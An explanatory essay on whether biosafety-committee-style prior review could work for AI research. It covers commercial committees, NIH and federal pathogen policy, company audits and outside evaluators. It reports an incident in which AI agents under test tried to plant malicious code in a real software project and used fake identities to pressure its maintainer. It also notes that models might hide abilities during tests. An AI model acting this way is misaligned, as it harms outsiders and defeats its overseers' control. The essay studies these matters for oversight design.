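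Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance at Boston University, said that the local rules could slow research and did not necessarily make anyone safer. An official at the Boston Public Health Commission disagreed, pointing to the commission's more frequent involvement and laboratory inspections. Neither offered accident figures. But the example of the two Cambridge companies suggests that a binding rule can at least get private laboratories to set up committees and answer questions about them.

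### Who represents the community

The unaffiliated members of IBCs are often scientists or biosafety experts, a problem that dates back to at least 1987. GAO found that year that genetic engineering was their most common background, even though committee chairs rated it the least valuable for an outside member. Only about a quarter of committees had an outside member from public health, the background that chairs valued most. Adelman told Undark that he did not think any institution was fulfilling NIH's hopes for public participation.

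An expert outsider can still be useful. The member who asked about the coronaviruses at Columbia had experience of clinical research, and someone without it might not have thought to ask. In GAO's survey, 76% of chairs said they would keep their outside members even if the rules did not require them. But a scientist from another institution may be more likely than people living near the laboratory to share the committee's assumptions about which risks are acceptable.

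Cambridge offers other residents free training to make it easier for them to serve. Sam Lipson, who chaired the city's biosafety committee, once met two people who had distributed flyers that wrongly warned of bioweapons research near MIT. He explained the city's rules and invited them to join an IBC. They declined, and he never heard from them again.

### Committees for hire

Clinics that test gene therapies often need an IBC only for those trials, so companies now run committees for them. In 2022 three companies ran more than 1,000 IBCs between them, according to Undark. Clinical Biosafety Services started in 2017 with one client and had more than 500 committees less than five years later. Its clients paid about $6,000 a year, and committee members earned around $150 per meeting. A competitor, Advarra, aimed to review proposals within six business days.

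The business has kept growing. Advarra's *IBC services* page now advertises committees for more than 1,500 research sites and review within ten days of submission. NIH's register, *Institutional Biosafety Committees with current registrations*, lists clinics with their commercial provider's name in brackets. Three entries under slightly different versions of the name Wagner Kapoor list three different providers.

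Advarra uses a core group of experts who sit on hundreds of committees, and it recruits community members in major cities who can join at short notice. A small clinic probably gets more expertise this way than it could find among its own staff. But the committee then lacks much of the local knowledge that is supposed to justify local review. Gillum wondered whether these committees represented the institution and the community. He said companies had asked him to serve as a community member despite his prominence in the field.

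Commercial providers also face a version of the conflict of interest Ebright described, since one that often says no could lose clients. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra replied that pay does not depend on the committee's decision and that rubber-stamping would damage the company's reputation. A flat fee protects individual members from this conflict, but a dissatisfied client can still take its next trial to a competitor.

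### Public minutes and the draft NIH policy

In February 2025 Hammond complained to NIH that the University of Southern California was not answering requests for its minutes, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The following month NIH announced the rule on posting minutes online, which took effect in June. Columbia University's minutes for 9 April 2026 are now public, whereas Undark had to wait months to see any.

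Some biosafety professionals worry about the risks of openness. Rebecca Moritz, the biosafety director at Colorado State University, supported transparency as long as it did not endanger intellectual property, security or researchers' safety. Virologists have received threats, and a laboratory's location can be sensitive. NIH lets institutions redact their minutes. Hammond, who had filed more than 1,000 requests for such records by 2007, argued that removing room numbers and details of security systems was usually enough.

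Online minutes make it easy to spot a committee that never meets. They are less help with experiments that researchers never submit. The draft policy that NIH published in August 2026 would go further on several points:

- Each institution would need an approved assurance, as Jordan proposed for AI, which would last four years. It would also have to give NIH information about its procedures. At present institutions only register their committees and update the details annually.
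- Institutions would post all incident reports online, including those too minor to send to NIH. Outsiders currently have to request reports under the Freedom of Information Act.
- The rules would cover naturally occurring pathogens as well as genetically modified organisms, at any institution with any NIH funding. In Hammond's sample of 100 institutions, a third of the committees had reviewed only recombinant DNA work. Modified plants would no longer be covered.
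- One member or a small group could approve certain low-risk work for the whole committee. This would legalise some of the expedited reviews that earlier surveys counted as violations, and might leave more time for dangerous projects.

The draft would not change who conducts the main review or who pays for most of the research. NIH would still enforce the rules through its funding conditions, and its table of the main changes does not list routine audits. NIH cannot by itself issue rules that apply to everyone and have the force of law. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, had asked for such rules, according to NIH's summary of their meeting (2026).

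Comments closed on 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) set a target of autumn 2026 for a final policy, but NIH does not appear to have published one by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines will probably apply until at least June 2027.

### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The federal government has already moved part of the decision about the most dangerous biology away from the institution. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and that could seriously harm society. Research that might produce such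 an outcome can receive federal money only after a national body has reviewed it.

The policy divides the work as follows:

| Stage | Local responsibility | Federal responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying for money | The researcher decides whether the project falls under the policy and attests to the answer. If it might, the researcher and a local review entity analyse the risks and benefits. | None |
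| While an agency considers funding | The researcher and the review entity write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. | The agency checks the researcher's answer. The national body recommends what to do, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides. |
| During the research | The review entity checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. | The agency reviews and approves changes to the plan. |
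| When a researcher says the policy does not apply | The institution confirms the answer. | The national body may audit up to 25% of these answers each year. |

The local review entity is a new body, separate from the IBC. It needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, and none may have a conflict of interest with the research under review. The government encourages but does not require institutions to include IBC members and local residents, so the entity could consist entirely of insiders. Unlike an IBC, it must weigh the benefits of an experiment against the possible harm to society. The IBC still reviews containment.

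This partly answers Ebright's objection, because an institution can no longer clear its own riskiest federally funded projects. But the national body sees only the projects that someone flags, and the researcher is the first to judge whether a project should be flagged. The body also relies on a risk assessment that the researcher helped to write. The audits could catch people who wrongly say the policy doesn't apply to them, but the government has capped the number of audits without setting a minimum.

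The penalties are tougher than a request to redo old reviews. A researcher who discovers that a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such work can cost both the researcher and the institution their current federal funding and make them ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

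Privately funded work remains a gap in oversight. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must look for high-risk projects that have other funding and report them each year, but they do not send those projects to the national body. The U.S. government only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation.

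The definitions may also be hard to apply. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said agencies could implement the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). ASM, the main American society for microbiologists, fears the broad categories will block research needed to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported.

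The policy is unclear about how many institutions need a review entity. One passage requires an entity only at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with dangerous gain-of-function potential. Another requires every institution that receives any federal life sciences funding to have one within 180 days of the policy's issue, by mid-January 2027.

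## Whether the model fits AI research

Better funding and stricter enforcement might get the committees that never met to do their work, but wouldn't make AI experiments easier to judge. People know much less about a new AI model than about a familiar virus, and the model can do harm far from the laboratory. The most capable models also belong to companies that don't depend on research grants.

### Classifying the danger in advance

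An IBC usually reviews work with an organism whose effects doctors have already seen. Someone training a new AI model may have no similar evidence to start from, because some of the model's abilities may appear only during training.

In *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) examined what AI regulators could learn from the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces rules covering more than 80 pathogens and toxins. They found that a list works well for known dangers with known precautions, partly because everyone can see what it covers. But it misses pathogens that somebody could engineer to be more dangerous, which they consider the largest biological risk. The three former government officials they interviewed agreed.

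Predicting the danger instead is also difficult. In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered whether regulators could judge a pathogen by its genetic sequence. It concluded that predictions of traits such as virulence would take decades, and perhaps more than a century, to become reliable enough for regulation. It suggested that scientists put a "yellow flag" on worrying sequences in a database. Anderson-Samways and Acharya propose a similar approach for AI, in which evaluators would record the early behaviours and training choices that preceded dangerous abilities in past models, then take more care with new models that share them.

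They prefer Canada's biosafety rules, which combine a list with case-by-case assessment. A Canadian laboratory that studies human pathogens needs a licence, and to get one it must plan for the risks of its own work, including those from engineered organisms. But the evidence that this works better is thin, consisting mostly of policy documents and favourable expert opinion rather than accident figures.

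AI companies also tend to plan for dangers they have already identified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The grades measure what companies promised, so some may do more than they wrote down.

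Jordan's risk groups may still be workable for much university research, although none of these authors argues this. Many AI experiments start from an existing model, much as the new constructs that IBCs assess start from a parent organism. For example, the self-modifying agent would run on an existing language model, which the developer has presumably tested. A committee could start from those test results and ask what the new tools and internet access would add. This would help less at a company training the most capable model so far, because no earlier model shows what the new one will be able to do.

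AI researchers can also pause training, test a saved copy of the model in isolation, and continue only if the results are acceptable, an option virologists mostly lack. A committee could therefore approve the work one stage at a time. However, Stelling and colleagues warn that an advanced AI system, unlike a virus, might conceal dangerous abilities during tests.

Committees could test how well early classification works by recording the expected risk group before each experiment and comparing it with the abilities researchers later measure. If committees often guessed too low, a single review before the experiment would not be enough.

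### Harm that travels over networks

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the kind of accident that prior review is supposed to prevent. Its staff were running a routine test of AI agents' cyberattack skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code.

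AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

A reviewer reading the plan would probably have asked why the agents needed the open internet when their assigned targets were simulated company networks. Staff might have been able to block all sites except the few the tasks required. The reviewer could also have asked who would monitor the agents. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Disabling the filters is easier to defend because AISI wanted to know what the models could do for someone who misused them, but it made the open connection riskier.

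Clearer warnings to the models might not have been enough. When AISI replayed the scenario in a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Technical limits look more promising, and they are practical for at least some work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a change the company made after one of its research models gained limited access.

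This is easier to see in hindsight. AISI specialises in testing AI and chose the permissive conditions deliberately, so a university committee with less expertise might have approved the same plan. But MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that AISI has since changed its procedures and now warns that agents in research settings can cause harm by exceeding their authorised scope. That is a good reason to have such experiments reviewed first, whether or not the reviewers are local.

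Local reviewers who know an institution's systems would be well placed to check the controls on an experiment, because the institution usually decides which networks the experiment can reach, who holds the passwords and who monitors the logs.

The people at risk from AI research may live anywhere, however. When Harvard and MIT planned recombinant DNA research in 1976, the people of Cambridge had an obvious claim to be heard because the laboratories were in their city. A local board met in public twice a week that autumn, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, and residents called for regular laboratory inspections that went beyond the federal rules. The maintainer of the software project had no similar claim to be heard by AISI. An infection can cross borders too, but it will usually reach laboratory workers and their neighbours first,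 whereas an AI agent can reach someone on another continent as easily as someone next door.

Local reviewers may also lack information. AISI was testing models that Anthropic and OpenAI had built, and a developer may know about troubling behaviour unknown to a committee elsewhere. A public record of incidents and their test conditions would show how much this lack of information matters. If most incidents came from careless network settings, local committees could prevent many of them. A national body that circulated warnings would be more useful if most came from behaviour that developers had already seen.

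### Power over companies

Companies that pay for their own AI research have no NIH grant to lose, so a review committee would need some other source of power over them.

| Source of power | Whom it reaches | Consequence of breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|
| NIH grant conditions | Institutions with NIH support for recombinant DNA research | NIH can suspend, limit or end the funding |
| Select agent law | Nearly everyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin | Loss of registration, or civil or criminal penalties |
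| California's SB-53 | Large developers of the most advanced AI | Fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published framework |
| White House Accord | Six companies that accepted its first deadlines | Unclear, because the commitments are voluntary |

The select agent programme is the main alternative to local review that Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider. A laboratory must register for each agent it wants to use and pass a federal inspection first. Inspectors return before each three-year renewal and at least once in between, often without warning. The programme suspended or revoked 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016, and had about 300 registered institutions in 2016. Between 2014 and 2021 it received 113 requests to do experiments that might be restricted. Twenty met the definition of a restricted experiment, and officials refused eight.

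Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably reduced risk, and that a similar licence could cover the development of the highest-risk AI models. The figures show that officials use their powers, which can't be said of many IBCs, but they don't show how many accidents the programme prevented. AI also has no close equivalent to a vial of a listed pathogen, so Congress would first have to decide what the licence should cover.

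California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risks, including those from internal deployment. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation. They also found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" to keep their discretion, even over whether to pause development. A developer could presumably reduce its legal risk by promising less. Lawmakers could instead require each company to maintain a review committee, as Cambridge and Boston do for recombinant DNA work.

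The newest federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

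Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some companies may hire auditors before anyone knows what standards the auditors will apply. The deadlines also don't cover universities or smaller companies. An IBC's main job is to decide whether an experiment can start, and an auditor who checks whether a safety team follows its procedures doesn't necessarily do that.

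It is too early to know whether the Accord will restrain anyone. A good test will come when an auditor objects to something a company badly wants to do. If the company goes ahead and faces no consequences, the case for a law will be stronger.

### Finding reviewers who are expert and independent

An IBC's unaffiliated members can vote on a project, but they depend heavily on what the researcher submits. AI companies have recently tried giving reviewers much better access, but without the same formal power.

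According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires a model to pass an internal review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The review before staff use addresses the danger that led Stix and colleagues to propose boards for internal deployment. Internal reviewers can know the systems very well, but they have the conflict of interest that Ebright sees in IBCs. The conflict is probably stronger at a company, because a delayed model can cost it far more than a delayed grant costs a university.

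OpenAI and Anthropic have also brought in outside evaluators. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

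These evaluators can probably learn far more about a project than a community member who reads a protocol before a meeting. Their main power, though, seems to be publishing their findings rather than voting on whether the work goes ahead. METR has been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In November it said an Anthropic risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. But Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of that acceleration, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

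Another option is an internal audit team that reports directly to the company's board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that in-house auditors create less of a security risk than outside firms but raise more doubts about independence. They favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Internal audit would be new for many companies, since seven of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on it.

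Government inspectors would be more independent of the companies, but agencies might struggle to recruit them. Most laboratory staff interviewed by GAO thought that select agent inspectors had suitable expertise, and many inspectors have doctorates. However, a former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that some recruits came straight from university and received only five days of training. Anderson-Samways and Acharya doubt that the government could hire AI experts as easily, because private companies pay so much more.

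None of these arrangements clearly gives the public a seat. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues from the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors that self-policing by experts is never enough. METR and Apollo Research are outside the AI companies but still part of the AI field. METR's presence at both companies suggests that there are few qualified evaluators.

Researchers could give the files of past projects, including some that went wrong, to company staff, outside evaluators and a committee with community members. They could then compare which problems each group found and missed.

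### Whether review changes research, and how long it takes

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review provides some of the best evidence on reviewing AI research in advance. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines responds before the university's AI institute releases the funding.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) reported in *ESR* that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for further work on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the small projects, panel members raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

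The evaluators surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and people from 23 projects replied. Of those, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research. With so few replies, the true figure could plausibly be between 37% and 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. The survey also left out the large grants, all of which had received closer scrutiny.

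The interviews suggest that "influenced" often meant something modest. Bernstein and colleagues interviewed researchers from 15 projects, and only four people could name a concrete change. In one substantial change, a team studying well-being in buildings considered making privacy its main research question. Another researcher said the panel's advice about data collection had come too late, because the data were already collected.

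The study had no comparison group and no measure of what the researchers would have done without the review. Some had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The review's founders wrote the study, although they brought in other researchers to conduct the interviews. Still, everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the process again.

The programme has since grown, and by November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) submission to the National Science Foundation. The panel or the researchers identified possible deliberate misuse in 61% of the AI institute's projects. In one case, a team planned to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The team consulted officials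 and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. The submission gives no newer figure for how often review changes a project.

Most of the panel's work concerns problems such as bias and inequality, which an IBC-style committee might not consider. The chemical case is closer to what Jordan had in mind. It also shows a limit of prior review, because the panel could identify the danger before anyone had a good way to handle it.

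Evidence from companies is weaker. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* also includes 2023 interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight of their organisations had a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of these boards could decide whether work went ahead, but the only board in the technology sector could not. Thirteen interviewees saw a conflict between responsible AI and profit, and none could give a clear threshold for calling a board successful. Some boards counted reviews or problems caught, and one interviewee suggested that not being sued might be a sign of success. The researchers deliberately chose a small group of technical staff, who may not have seen everything their boards did, so the numbers are weak evidence about companies in general.

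Review times vary widely. Stanford's panel gives feedback over one to two weeks. At one financial company, low-risk approvals were almost instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month. A health organisation could take more than a year to approve a tool that worked with electronic patient records. Select agent registration can also be slow. One laboratory official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that a colleague expected to wait a year.

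Waiting a few weeks for review might be tolerable for a university project with a long grant cycle. It would be harder to accept at a company that changes its experiments every day, unless the committee approved a range of experiments in advance and reviewed only those outside it. To measure the benefit of review, a funder could record research plans before and after it, have independent experts judge whether the changes made the research safer, and compare the reviewed projects with similar ones that had no review.
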